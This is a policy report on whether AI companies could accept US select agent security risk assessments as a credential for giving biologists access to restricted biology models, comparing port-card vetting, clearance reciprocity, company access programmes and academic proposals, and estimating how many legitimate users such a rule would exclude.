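In covert tests for GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2011), investigators got into several ports using counterfeit cards, genuine cards obtained by fraud, and false reasons for needing access. Transport Topics quoted the findings in *GAO Exposes Security Lapses of TWIC Program at Ports*. Homeland Security accepted all of GAO's recommendations. A card reader can catch a counterfeit, but it will accept a genuine card that the TSA issued to someone who used false documents.

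In *TWIC Background Checks are Not as Reliable as They Could Be* (2016), the Homeland Security inspector general found that the TSA was missing signs of this kind of fraud. Enrolment staff wrote 527,956 notes about applicants between March 2014 and December 2015, but the officials who decided the applications never reviewed them. Many of the notes were probably harmless, but in some the staff warned of forged documents, such as a Social Security card "typed on the front and pieced together on the back".

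The TSA accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations. By July 2016 about 98 per cent of enrolment staff had completed training in spotting forged documents.

The card's effect on port safety is less clear. GAO found in 2013 that a trial of card readers had produced incomplete and inaccurate results. Congress then ordered a study of the card's effectiveness, which appeared in 2019. DHS OIG's *DHS Did Not Fully Comply with Requirements in the Transportation Security Card* (2021) reported the study's conclusion that the programme's benefits were unlikely to outweigh its costs. The card was good at identifying known or suspected terrorists, but the researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of a port's other defences.

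The inspector general asked Homeland Security to act on these findings or justify leaving them out of its plans. The department disagreed, saying its existing plan was adequate. But in July 2026 the department agreed to all seven of GAO's latest recommendations, including one to find a way to keep people with cancelled cards out of secure areas.

An AI company that accepted a scanned letter would be less able to confirm a person's identity than a port guard without a card reader, because the guard can compare the person's face with a photograph.

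### Reuse between government agencies

The TSA uses the same background check for the port card and for the endorsement that lets truck drivers carry hazardous materials, so in some states a driver with a port card can get the endorsement for $41 instead of $85.25. But the endorsement expires when the original check does, which is a sensible rule because it stops people from using an old check to get a new full-term credential. A driver whose check is three years old gets an endorsement that lasts only two years.

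In each year from 2019 to 2024, under 3 per cent of applicants for the endorsement used the discount. The TSA attributes this to how few drivers need both credentials. Reuse has been much more common where the TSA made it automatic. Since 2020, eligible port card holders have qualified for PreCheck, the TSA's faster airport screening, without a separate application, and about 2 million had used their cards this way by October 2024.

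Both arrangements rely on the TSA's own check. The TSA explored letting workers use the port card to enter defence sites, but the effort failed because the Defense Department had different security and vetting standards.

Security clearances, which give people access to classified information, have a much stronger rule. A 2018 directive from the Director of National Intelligence, *Reciprocity of Background Investigations and National Security Adjudications*, generally requires agencies to accept one another's investigations and decisions at the same or a higher level. The receiving agency must look the person up in shared databases and decide within five business days. It normally can't ask for a new application form or repeat the checks.

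Under the directive's exceptions, an agency can refuse to accept a clearance if new information raises doubts about the person, the investigation is more than seven years old, or the first agency granted the clearance only temporarily.

Getting one organization to accept another's check still takes work. Federal Times' *Federal agencies don't trust each other's security clearances* (2024) reports that 17 of the 31 agencies GAO surveyed said they sometimes distrusted other agencies' clearance processes. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2024) reports that 28 of the 31 said the databases sometimes lacked information they needed to make a decision. The sample doesn't represent the whole government, but these agencies had problems despite having common rules and access to one another's records, which an AI company lacks.

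Nobody knows how often agencies accept one another's clearances, because the official data are unreliable. The Office of Personnel Management agreed to the recommendations the Government Accountability Office (GAO) made to it, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sent no formal comments. GAO still described the data as unreliable in December 2025.

### Would a select agent approval qualify?

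The chemical programme could reuse the port card because the card addressed a similar threat, the law recognised it, and plants could check its current status. CISA would also vet workers who didn't have a card. Reuse worked in the sense that companies relied on the programme and wanted it back, but nobody has shown that it prevented an attack. GAO doesn't say how many workers qualified with an existing credential rather than through direct vetting.

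A select agent approval addresses a threat close to the one that worries AI companies, since both involve the misuse of biology. The approval suits a company's purpose if the company treats it only as evidence of what federal records show about a person, much as a chemical plant relied on the port card for a single fact.

An AI company has no way to look up the current status of an approval. A fairly cheap remedy, based on the port card, is that the Federal Select Agent Program could publish a list of the identifying numbers of people whose approvals had ended, without names or reasons, for companies to download each day. Companies would still need proof that a number was genuine and belonged to the person using it. The port card provides this proof with its chip and fingerprint, but a number typed into a form does not.

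AI companies also lack a legal basis for reusing existing checks. CISA's rules specified which credentials chemical plants could rely on, but no equivalent rule covers AI companies, which would depend on scientists' consent to get around the limits on disclosure. Even federal agencies face restrictions on reusing FBI checks. Until 2025, FBI policy required them to collect new fingerprints for each purpose outside criminal justice. They can now reuse a set if they confirm the person's identity biometrically, but the law still requires a new search of criminal records for each new need.

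An AI company could meet the last condition itself by offering other ways to qualify, but these wouldn't be equivalent to select agent approval. A chemical worker without a port card could still be checked against the same terrorist watchlist, while a biologist generally can't get the FBI's search without seeking select agent approval.

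## What AI companies and access proposals ask of biologists

AI companies decide for themselves what evidence to ask for. OpenAI's published criteria for its biology programmes mostly concern the scientist's employer, and mention neither select agent registration nor a security risk assessment.

### OpenAI approves organisations

Trusted Access for Biology Research, the broadest of OpenAI's programmes, covers its mainline models. OpenAI accepts applications from people who can verify their identity, affiliation and authority to apply for their organisation. It can ask for further documents at any point, including after approval.

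As part of its terms, OpenAI also asks the organisation to confirm that staff can report misconduct, that it has controls against malicious insiders, and that a named person watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and can use the models only for the kinds of research in its approved application. It generally has to cover OpenAI's costs if its own breach of the terms leads to claims from third parties.

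The insider controls OpenAI asks for include "background checks where appropriate", the closest it comes to asking for something like the FBI check. A university with a registered laboratory could cite the FBI checks on its staff. But those cover people with access to select agents, and the people who want the AI model may be computational biologists in another building who have not had the check.

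Through its special access programme, OpenAI lets approved life science institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, where the same knowledge could help a drug developer or an attacker. It still blocks answers associated with weapons and monitors for abuse.

### The two tiers of GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI also has a family of models built for the life sciences. Its help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, as of November 2026, describes two tiers of access. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Research is for "frontier biological work" and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI offers to a limited set of organisations. An organisation with Discovery access needs a further review to get Research access.

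OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users. This is sensible, because frontier work would probably set off many false alarms. But it means that OpenAI relies more on its initial review for the users with the most capable model, and a mistake in that review could do more harm.

To pass the review described in OpenAI's application form, *Request access*, an organisation must do research with a clear public benefit, give access only to people with "a defined, approved need", and remove them promptly when that need ends. The requirement for an approved need is similar to the legitimate-need rule for select agents. The person who submits the form then goes through a government ID check and supplies basic information about the business.

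That ID check covers the applicant. Once OpenAI activates access, the organisation's administrators invite approved colleagues by email address and turn the model on for them. In the case of the postdoctoral researcher who left her university for a vaccine start-up, her employer would apply and then add her. The published criteria would not require anyone to ask about her old FBI check.

In the United States, the principal investigator (the scientist who runs the laboratory) or a designated lead applies on behalf of an academic laboratory through a separate route. One laboratory's approval doesn't extend to the rest of its university.

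OpenAI also sponsors access for developers of defensive tools and accepts applications from anywhere in the world. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds software to screen DNA orders, among the first participants. Such a company has no obvious need to keep pathogens. If OpenAI required select agent approval, it would probably shut out some of the people working to prevent an attack.

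### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic separates financial support for scientists from access to restricted biology. Principal investigators at universities and non-profits can get a plan for themselves and their laboratory staff by proving that they run a real laboratory, but this proof doesn't give them access to restricted biology. Anthropic also gives some researchers free credits, and tells them that the credits don't exempt them from its usage policy or give them access to non-public models.

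In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that restrictions on Fable meant biologists and chemists would have to keep using its Opus-class models for now. It was working with the US government on a programme to give life sciences professionals access to its Mythos-class models for research and development, and had enrolled the first participants.

It is less clear what these participants have to prove. Because the government is involved, this is the most natural place to use a federal check, since an agency could confirm a scientist's approval with her consent. But "life sciences professionals" would be an odd description of a programme open only to people with access to anthrax and similar agents.

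Google DeepMind asks much less of people who want to use AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) reports that anyone can use a version hosted by Google. People who want to download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, must show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. This condition is partly a safety check and partly a way to protect Google's commercial interests. Google learns where someone works but very little about their record or intentions.

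### Four risk levels for biological tools

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, after interviewing tool developers, funders and biosecurity experts. The framework covers specialised tools trained on biological data, such as protein design models, rather than general chatbots. It sorts these tools by how much they could help someone cause harm, and sets different conditions for downloading a tool and for using it on the developer's servers.

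| Risk level | Example | Who can download the full model | Who can use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether proteins interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of protein or genome sequences that nobody has validated in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns a virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
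| 4, high | A model trained on dangerous pathogens and new experimental data about their variants | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

The hosted version has less strict access requirements because the developer can monitor its use and keep the safeguards in place. Someone who downloads the full model can remove the safeguards and pass copies to others.

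A user might need only a working institutional email address and a link to a relevant organisation to count as identifiable and legitimate. A user who has to show a reason for access would also complete a video call or ID check and give some evidence of belonging to the scientific community, such as publications. For a specific project, the developer would look at grant documents or ask a colleague who knows the plans.

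The framework doesn't include a search of criminal or intelligence records, even at the highest level. A scientist with a grant and a publication record could meet every condition while secretly having links to a terrorist group.

Carter and Butchello worried instead that tests of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions over newer groups and scientists in poorer countries. Several of their interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a human, rather than an automated system, to assess the evidence. A mandatory FBI check would make this bias worse, since scientists abroad can't apply for one.

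### Institutions that vouch for their researchers

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that software can't reliably tell whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so companies should pay more attention to who is designing it. They borrow their approach from banks, which have to verify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions.

A researcher would apply through her institution, which would confirm her identity, her role and the purpose of her work. The AI company would keep a list of institutions it trusts to confirm these details, with stricter criteria for riskier models. An institution could also sponsor a visiting scholar or an independent researcher, and its reputation with the company would suffer if that person misused the model.

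The company would then screen the model's output for patterns that didn't fit the user's stated purpose. A reviewer would probably let a flu vaccine developer continue generating sequences that resembled viral proteins, but the company would want an explanation if someone who had said he studied mitochondria did the same. It could cut off an institution that repeatedly vouched for problem users, and companies would share lists of the people and institutions they had excluded.

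Feldman and colleagues use the Federal Select Agent Program as one of their main precedents. They say the government decides which agents to regulate and who is legally barred from access, while institutions decide who gets access and supervise them. This understates the government's role, because a laboratory can't give anyone access until a federal agency has approved that person.

Vouching by an institution doesn't include anything like the FBI's search. Feldman and colleagues propose that companies instead check government lists, including those of sanctioned people and terrorist organisations, and turn away anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. Companies can already do this cheaply, but the FBI check might catch someone under secret investigation, who wouldn't normally appear on a public list.

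They propose federal vetting of individual researchers for the riskiest models, perhaps by the Department of Energy or the CDC, with institutions still doing most of the evaluation. They think this is probably their hardest option to carry out, because it would need dedicated money and staff. They don't suggest counting existing select agent approvals towards it, though the CDC already helps run that system, which would be a natural place to start.

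The plan depends on institutions knowing their staff and being willing to act on what they know, which the Army failed to do with Bruce Ivins. Feldman and colleagues concede that no access system fully solves the problem of insiders and that a hostile government could set up a front institution. They expect vouching to work mainly against people acting alone.

They also treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. This seems hasty, because a university might refuse an independent researcher when its lawyers dislike the liability or nobody has time to supervise her.

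### Screening people who use sensitive data

Controls on who can use a model do less good if people can train a similar one themselves. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes restricting some of the data needed for that training. It cites Evo 2, a genome model whose developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. The model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses, but improved when researchers trained it further on data from some of the excluded viruses.

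The proposal sorts newly created data into five levels, from 0 to 4. Nearly all biological data would stay at level 0, with no restrictions. Requirements would increase with each level, from managed access to accreditation of the user's identity, then approval of the intended use, and finally "pre-screening" at level 4. That level covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their known natural forms.

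Bloomfield and colleagues don't define pre-screening. It could mean a records check like the FBI's, an interview, or a review by the scientist's employer. Each would catch different people, so the choice would largely determine how much protection the top level gave.

A select agent approval would fit this proposal better than it fits a chatbot. For the two highest levels, Bloomfield and colleagues propose secure computing environments, where scientists bring their code to the data and can take out only results that somebody has checked. The data would stay in one controlled place, much as a pathogen stays in a registered laboratory, and the operator could supervise everyone who entered.

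They also ask that the criteria be objective and apply to all scientists, including those in private companies. Decisions should come within a guaranteed time, and scientists should be able to appeal to an independent body. The FBI check does well on objective criteria and already covers companies, but it allows appeals only over factual errors. A new pathogen data board could recognise the approval as evidence, but it would need its own appeals process for applicants it rejected.

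### A digital credential for researchers

*Know Your Researcher Bio* (Chew, 2026) describes a prototype portable credential built at a hackathon in April 2026. A researcher would go through one review and use the result with several AI tools and DNA companies.

A biologist would submit evidence of her identity, employer and intended work. A human reviewer would decide which activities to approve, such as using restricted AI biology tools or ordering low-risk DNA. The issuer would then sign a digital credential, which she would keep in an electronic wallet in her browser.

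When she applied to an AI company, its software would check that:

- a trusted issuer had signed the credential
- it hadn't expired and the issuer hadn't revoked it
- the person presenting it was its holder
- it covered the activity she wanted.

The company would see a pseudonym, the activities she was approved for and an expiry date, but not the evidence behind the decision. It would apply its own rules, so a valid credential wouldn't guarantee access. If the software couldn't get a recent copy of the list of revoked credentials, it would refuse her.

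Chew tested the verification software on 22 cases, including revoked credentials and attempts to use someone else's credential, and it made the expected decision every time. The people and credentials were fictional, and the tests simulated the step in which holders prove their identity. As Chew acknowledges, the results show that the software follows its rules, but not that reviewers would approve the right people.

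Chew leaves open who should issue the credential and on what authority. The paper doesn't mention the security risk assessment, but a reviewer could easily treat a biologist's existing approval as one piece of evidence. This would also help protect her privacy, because the AI company would learn that she was cleared to use its biology tools but not that she worked with anthrax.

The issuer would still need someone to tell it when her approval ended. Chew's design keeps nationality out of the software's advice to reviewers, but the FBI has to restrict some scientists because of their citizenship. A reviewer who gave extra credit for an FBI approval would therefore be taking citizenship into account indirectly.

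None of these four proposals names the security risk assessment as a credential for AI access, so the case for using it has to combine parts of them. Feldman and colleagues argue that the riskiest models may need federal vetting of individuals, and the FBI already does something similar for access to pathogens. Chew's prototype suggests how another organisation could rely on the result without seeing the person's file.

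### What DNA companies ask their customers

Companies that make DNA to order already vet biologists they have never met. They compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and look more closely at the customer if they find a match.

According to Carter and Butchello, good practice for DNA companies is to check that a customer ordering a harmless sequence belongs to a suitable institution. When an order matches a pathogen or toxin, companies also look into the customer's identity, scientific standing and plans. They often ask for documents showing that the institution is legitimate and for signed approval from its biosafety officer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative framework would ask less of someone who wanted the AI tools it considers riskiest. The difference is reasonable, because DNA companies ship physical material and AI tools produce only designs.

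A 2024 US federal framework called for companies to screen orders and verify customers' identities, as Feldman and colleagues describe. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan proposed making such measures mandatory. In April 2026, Chew described the policy as still under revision.

Federal rules treat some genetic material as a select agent in its own right, including nucleic acids that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. The law requires a customer who wants this material to be registered, so the DNA company cannot accept a good explanation instead.

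Many DNA orders match only a harmless part of a select agent's genome, such as a fragment for a diagnostic test, and the customer may not need to be registered. Proof of registration would still be good evidence of legitimacy, since inspectors have visited the organisation and reviewed its plans. But a DNA company that required it would turn away makers of tests and vaccines who never handle the live agent. The company would also have to confirm that the person placing the order was acting for the registered organisation, as an AI company would.

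Chew cites a 2026 article by Edison, Toner and Esvelt that calls for the government to regulate fragments of this kind as select agents. If the government did so, more biologists would need access approvals for their ordinary work, and the approvals would become more useful to AI companies.

### Matching the FBI check to these demands

The table sets the main things these schemes try to establish against what an AI company could learn from a select agent approval.

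| What the company or institution wants to know | Where the demand appears | What the approval offers |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person who they claim to be? | OpenAI; Carter and Butchello | The FBI has matched fingerprints to a name, but a company can't use them to identify someone online |
| Does a real research organisation stand behind them? | OpenAI; Feldman and colleagues | Good evidence while the approval lasts, because a registered laboratory requested it |
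| Does the employer control who uses its AI accounts? | OpenAI | Very little, because inspectors look at how it controls pathogens |
| Are they a working scientist? | Carter and Butchello | Very little, because cleaners and IT staff can have approvals |
| Does their project need this tool or data? | Carter and Butchello; Bloomfield and colleagues | Nothing about AI, though the government has reviewed the laboratory's planned work with pathogens |
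| Has the government barred them, or does it suspect them? | Feldman and colleagues | Better evidence than a company could get elsewhere, from records that include classified files |
| Is their permission still current? | Chew | The government knows, but an AI company can't look it up |

The FBI check is best at identifying people with disqualifying records, a task these schemes mostly leave to others or skip. Companies lose little by leaving the FBI out if most would-be attackers have clean records, as Ivins did. But the check could stop a known member of a terrorist group who sought access through a respectable employer, whereas checking that person's email address, publications and grants would not.

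The approval would save a company very little work, because the company would still have to verify the user's identity, employer and project. The simplest use would be within OpenAI's existing system, where an organisation could cite a user's current approval as their background check and OpenAI could keep all its other conditions. This wouldn't need a new credential, and colleagues without an approval could go through an ordinary employment check.

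## How many legitimate users would be shut out

An AI company that required a select agent approval from everyone who used its restricted biology models would shut out most biologists. Few people would lose access if the company let employers cite some other check for staff without the approval. The number of legitimate users shut out depends on how many people hold an approval and how many have a good reason to use the models.

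### Who holds an approval

The most recent count is 8,902 people with approvals at the end of 2024. It comes from the annual report published in September 2025, the latest listed on CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* page. The Federal Select Agent Program sorts these people's 9,225 approvals by type of employer.

| Employer | Approvals | Share of total | Rough average per registered entity |
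|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 3,517 | 38% | 42 |
| Federal government | 2,763 | 30% | 92 |
| Companies | 1,221 | 13% | 31 |
| State and local government | 972 | 11% | 15 |
| Private non-profits | 752 | 8% | 65 |

The averages are approximate because they rely on rounded percentages, but federal laboratories clearly have the largest approved workforces. They make up 13 per cent of registered entities and hold 30 per cent of the approvals.

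The programme doesn't publish a breakdown by job, but holders include support staff such as animal carers and maintenance workers, so fewer than 8,902 are scientists. If support staff made up a plausible 30 per cent of holders, about 6,200 scientists and technicians would remain.

Not all approved scientists study human disease. The Department of Agriculture is the main regulator for 37 of the 230 registered entities, and the agents those 37 most often register include bacteria that attack potatoes and rice. An approval doesn't show which kind of work its holder does, so a company that treated it as a sign of expertise in human viruses would sometimes admit a specialist in crop disease.

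### The 2025 changes to the list

The government removed five agents from the list on 16 January 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. Three were species of Brucella, the bacteria that cause brucellosis. The others were African horse sickness virus and a mould that infects crops.

Brucella had been the most commonly registered agent among laboratories that deal mainly with the CDC. The CDC's final rule in the Federal Register, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), reported that 112 of the 236 registered entities had Brucella in July 2024. Only three of the 112 had no other select agents or toxins, and the CDC expected those three to leave the programme.

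The CDC didn't estimate how many people would lose their approvals. If the three departing laboratories were of average size, they had about 120 approved staff in total, or 1.3 per cent of all holders. The larger effect may be at the other 109, where anyone who worked only on Brucella no longer has a legitimate need for access to select agents. The number of holders could have fallen noticeably since the 2024 count, though new staff working on other agents may have offset some of the fall.

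The postdoctoral researcher in the earlier example, whose university hired her to work on brucellosis, wouldn't need an approval if she started today, because the government has decided that her bacterium is less of a threat than it had thought. If an AI company required the approval, that decision would perversely keep her from using the AI model.

The list also changes slowly. The CDC first asked for comments on removing Brucella in March 2020, and 325 of the 335 replies supported removing at least one species. The change took effect almost five years later. An AI company that based access on the list would be relying on a standard that changes far more slowly than its models.

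The same rule moved Nipah virus into Tier 1. This probably didn't create any new holders, because all eight entities registered for Nipah were already registered for other Tier 1 agents. However, staff who had worked only on Nipah would now need a suitability assessment.

### The highest possible coverage

Coverage is the share of legitimate users who hold an approval. Dividing the number of approval holders (8,902) by the size of a group gives the highest coverage that group could have, because it assumes that every holder belongs to the group and wants to use the model.

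Researchers who work on dangerous pathogens are the hardest group to count. The government keeps a register of people with access to listed agents, but many dangerous pathogens aren't on the list. The figure of 20,000 in the table is only an illustration.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts well over 100,000 medical scientists in the United States, and it counts microbiologists and biochemists separately. An estimate of 100,000 biological and medical scientists in the country is therefore low.

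When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, it said that more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold 2, an earlier version of Google DeepMind's protein model.

| Group | Size used | Calculation | Highest possible coverage | People shut out for each one admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers on dangerous pathogens | 20,000 (illustrative) | 8,902 ÷ 20,000 | 44.5% | 1.2 |
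| US biological and medical scientists | 100,000 (low) | 8,902 ÷ 100,000 | 8.9% | 10 |
| Users of AlphaFold 2 | 2,000,000 | 8,902 ÷ 2,000,000 | 0.45% | 224 |

The two larger groups include many people who would never notice a restriction. Someone who uses AlphaFold to study a yeast enzyme has little need for help with dangerous viruses, and a scientist running trials of a heart drug may never ask an AI model anything that triggers a biological safeguard. If only a tenth of the 100,000 American scientists needed the restricted capabilities, and every approval holder were among them, 89 per cent of those who needed the capabilities would hold an approval.

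But that second condition is very unlikely. Some holders are cleaners and guards, and some of the scientists will have no interest in the model. A more realistic formula allows for both:

**Coverage = 8,902 × s × u ÷ L**

If 70 per cent of holders are scientists or technicians, and 50 per cent of those have a use for the restricted model, about 3,100 holders would use it. These holders would be 31 per cent of legitimate users if there are 10,000 of them, and 3 per cent if there are 100,000.

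The result depends mostly on L, which depends on how much the company restricts. Coverage would be low if the requirement applied to all of virology, toxicology and molecular design, but could be much higher if it applied to only a few kinds of laboratory help.

### The biologists without an approval

Computational biologists are the most obvious group that would be shut out, because they're among the people most likely to want an AI model and least likely to handle a pathogen. A scientist can design a vaccine protein, model how an epidemic spreads or compare thousands of virus genomes without entering a registered laboratory. In many projects a colleague at another institution does the experiments, and only that colleague needs approval.

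Most people who design drugs and vaccines also don't need a security risk assessment for their work. Many study diseases that have never been on the select agent list. Others use weakened strains that the government has excluded from the rules, or amounts of a toxin too small to be regulated. In January 2025 the CDC raised the amount of certain cone snail toxins that a laboratory can hold without registering from 100 to 200 milligrams, partly to allow more research. Changes like this help research, but they also let more scientists work without an approval, so a smaller share of legitimate users would have the credential.

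Start-ups would be especially likely to be shut out. The Department of Agriculture's parallel rule, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (Federal Register, 2024), reports that there are 4,714 American firms in biotechnology research and development and that 98 per cent of them have fewer than 1,000 employees. The select agent programme had 55 registered companies and private non-profits in July 2024. Even if all 55 were biotechnology research firms, they would make up only 1.2 per cent of the industry.

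A start-up with a real need for select agents could register, but the CDC estimates in the Federal Register that registration takes 12 hours of staff time a week for eight months, at a cost of $29,069. The cost is probably higher for many firms, because the estimate leaves out the price of building a secure laboratory and uses a government hourly wage without adding benefits or overheads. The CDC doubles the wage to cover benefits and overheads when it calculates some of its own costs.

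The credential would also miss hospital and diagnostic laboratories that aren't registered. They can identify a select agent in a patient's sample without registering, as long as they report it and then destroy it or transfer it to a registered laboratory. In 2024 unregistered laboratories sent the CDC 23 per cent of its reports of agents found this way, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. They also reported 190 accidental releases, after which 876 people received medical checks or treatment, compared with 69 people at registered laboratories.

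Even among people who come into contact with select agents, well under 100 per cent have security risk assessment approval. A hospital technician who has just opened a plate of bacteria on an ordinary bench might have good reason to ask an AI model about the agent that causes tularaemia, but might not have approval. The law that governs the pathogen doesn't require the technician to have it, so an AI company that did would be stricter than the law.

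Nearly everyone abroad would also be shut out, because the FBI checks only people who are lawfully in the United States. This matters most for diseases that mainly affect other countries. Lassa fever, for example, is common in parts of West Africa. A Nigerian doctor who had treated it for a decade would fail the requirement, while an American technician who had once needed access to a freezer of Lassa samples could pass.

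Other people need a model only briefly. Carter and Butchello want developers to count peer review and attempts to reproduce results as legitimate reasons for access wherever possible. A statistician checking a paper about an AI model of anthrax proteins has such a reason without needing to handle anthrax.

### A requirement for a few capabilities

Requiring an approval makes most sense for help that is useful mainly to people who already handle select agents, such as detailed, interactive help with an experiment on a live, fully virulent Tier 1 agent. Only someone with access to the agent can carry out the experiment, and in the United States that person generally needs an approval by law. Outside the diagnostic laboratories, nearly everyone doing this work would therefore already have one.

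A user in the United States who wants hands-on help with growing such an agent but has no approval may be a student, a journalist or a scientist planning to register. All of them can manage with more general answers, so refusing would do them little harm. The user may also be planning to break the law, in which case refusing could prevent a disaster.

A narrow rule also shuts out far fewer people. If 6,000 people have a legitimate use for the restricted help and 5,000 of them hold an approval, coverage is 83 per cent and the rule shuts out 1,000 people. Applying the same rule to all 100,000 scientists in the earlier example would shut out at least 91,098. If each excluded person lost the same amount, the broad rule would have to prevent about 91 times as much harm as the narrow one to be justified. It would probably add only a little protection, because the narrow rule already restricts the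 most dangerous help.

Carter and Butchello expect fewer biological AI tools at their higher risk levels than at their lower ones, so a company might have to require the assessment for only a handful of tools or subjects. That would also help limit how many legitimate users are shut out.

AI capabilities aren't limited to the agents on the select agent list. Carter and Butchello consider a tool riskier if it works across many organisms. A model that can redesign one virus may be able to redesign another that the government has never listed. Experience with listed agents is therefore a poor guide to who has a legitimate need for this kind of help.

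One person who commented on the 2024 changes made a similar complaint, arguing that a list can't cope with unknown and engineered threats, and asked for a system based on risk. The CDC replied in the Federal Register that the law requires it to keep a list, though it might consider adding more tiers. Another commenter asked why the list omits H2N2, the type of influenza behind the 1957 pandemic. The CDC said only that it would keep reviewing the list. An AI company worried about pandemics would have to write rules for influenza however it handled select agents.

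A narrow requirement would also give the most dangerous help to the people with the most dangerous materials. An outsider who gets good advice about anthrax would still have to obtain it, while an approved insider may already have access to it. The rule would greatly reduce the number of people who could misuse the help, but it would raise the average ability of those who remained. The case for the rule survives this objection because people with access to a pathogen can already learn a lot from their colleagues. But the company should keep monitoring how approved users behave, particularly if it accepts the government's account of Bruce Ivins.

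An even narrower credential exists for a few kinds of work. Federal rules restrict certain experiments, such as making some agents resistant to drugs, and a laboratory must get specific permission before starting one. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received only two requests that met the definition of a restricted experiment, and approved both. An AI company would learn much more from this permission than from an access approval, because officials have looked at the experiment itself, but almost nobody would have such permission.

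Requiring a security risk assessment could be reasonable if it applied only to practical help with live Tier 1 agents inside the United States and the company could verify approvals. The rule would need exceptions for diagnostic laboratories and for scientists with an equivalent clearance abroad, but too many exceptions would leave little of the requirement.

### Accepting the approval alongside other evidence

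An AI company that accepted the approval as one of several ways to qualify would shut out nobody who could already get in, but it would not admit many more people. Every holder works with a registered laboratory, usually at a university, a government agency or an established company, the kinds of institution most likely to pass the AI company's review of employers. If 95 per cent of holders could already qualify through their employers, accepting the approval would admit at most 445 more people.

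Faster access is the more likely benefit. State and local public health laboratories hold 972 approvals, and during an outbreak their staff might need access to a restricted model within hours. A company that could confirm their approvals quickly might give them temporary access while it completed its usual review.

The approval could also be useful after someone has signed up. Carter and Butchello report that several experts they interviewed thought simple monitoring, such as tracking the number or pattern of a user's queries, could reveal unusual behaviour. They suggest that heavy users could face further verification. A biologist whose questions suddenly turned to plague might resolve the concern by showing that she had an approval and had just joined a plague laboratory. If she had no approval, the company could review her project in the ordinary way.

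Used this way, the approval helps explain behaviour that would otherwise look suspicious. Few legitimate users have it, but this does little harm because the company asks for it only when it is likely to be relevant and accepts other explanations.

### Opening the check to people without laboratory access

Congress could also raise coverage by letting biologists apply for the check without a laboratory's request. The FBI would then have to handle the extra applications.

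The table estimates the extra work if the people who already hold approvals are part of the group, everyone else applies in the first year, and each approval still lasts three years.

| People who need a check | New applicants | First-year applications compared with the 4,210 approvals granted in 2024 | Average extra applications a year after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 11,098 | 2.6 times as many | 3,699 |
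| 100,000 | 91,098 | 21.6 times as many | 30,366 |

The comparison overstates the FBI's current capacity, because not every approval needs a new check. In its first year, the larger group would bring 30 times as much work as the 3,007 applications of the 2023 financial year.

The government could spread the first applications over three years, which would cut the larger group's load to about 30,000 a year from the start, still ten times what the FBI handles now. A small unit can develop a backlog when it faces a deadline it isn't staffed for, as happened in 2003.

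Money is a smaller obstacle. At the FBI's estimate of $266 a check, 91,098 checks would cost the government about $24 million, followed by $8 million a year for renewals. Applicants would spend a total of about 137,000 hours on forms and $2 million on photographs, postage and travel. The cost per check could be higher while the FBI hired and trained analysts, or lower if it began to accept electronic fingerprints. Either way, AI companies or their customers could afford it. The port card shows that a federal agency can vet this many people if Congress sets it up to do so.

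Relying on a government office can also delay access. When funding for the health and agriculture departments lapsed, the Federal Select Agent Program ran with limited staff from 1 October to 12 November 2025. It had issued all its inspection reports on time in the three previous years, but issued 19 late because of the lapse. A new employee who needed approval to use an AI model might have faced a similar wait, although the late documents were inspection reports rather than access decisions.

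If 1 to 2 per cent of first-time applicants failed an expanded check, as estimated earlier, the FBI would bar roughly 900 to 1,800 of the 91,098. Going by the reasons for restriction in 2024, most would have immigration problems or old convictions, and few would be suspected terrorists. The failure rate could be higher among biologists in general, because laboratories would no longer choose whom to put forward, as they do now.

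An expanded check would keep the records search but drop the laboratory's oversight. A pass held by a computational biologist who applied from home would therefore provide less assurance than a current holder's, though an AI company might not be able to tell the two apart.

Expanding the assessments makes more sense for a group of about 20,000, which would nearly double the yearly workload. Employers could nominate people and report departures, which would preserve some of the oversight. For 100,000 people, the government would be building a new vetting system, and it would do better to design one for AI access than to extend one meant to control physical access to pathogens and toxins.

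### What select agent rules have cost research

The government's reasons for removing Brucella from the select agent list suggest how a strict access rule can hinder research. The Department of Agriculture wrote in the Federal Register that the rules had effectively prohibited some vaccine trials, including those that would have mixed vaccinated animals with naturally infected ones. Few couriers would carry the bacteria, so shipping became too expensive for many laboratories, and they shared fewer samples. Commenters on the CDC's rule said that fewer scientists were entering the field.

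The department also cites Valley fever, a fungal disease common in the American Southwest. The government took the fungus that causes it off the list in October 2012, and the department says more research and better outreach to people at risk followed.

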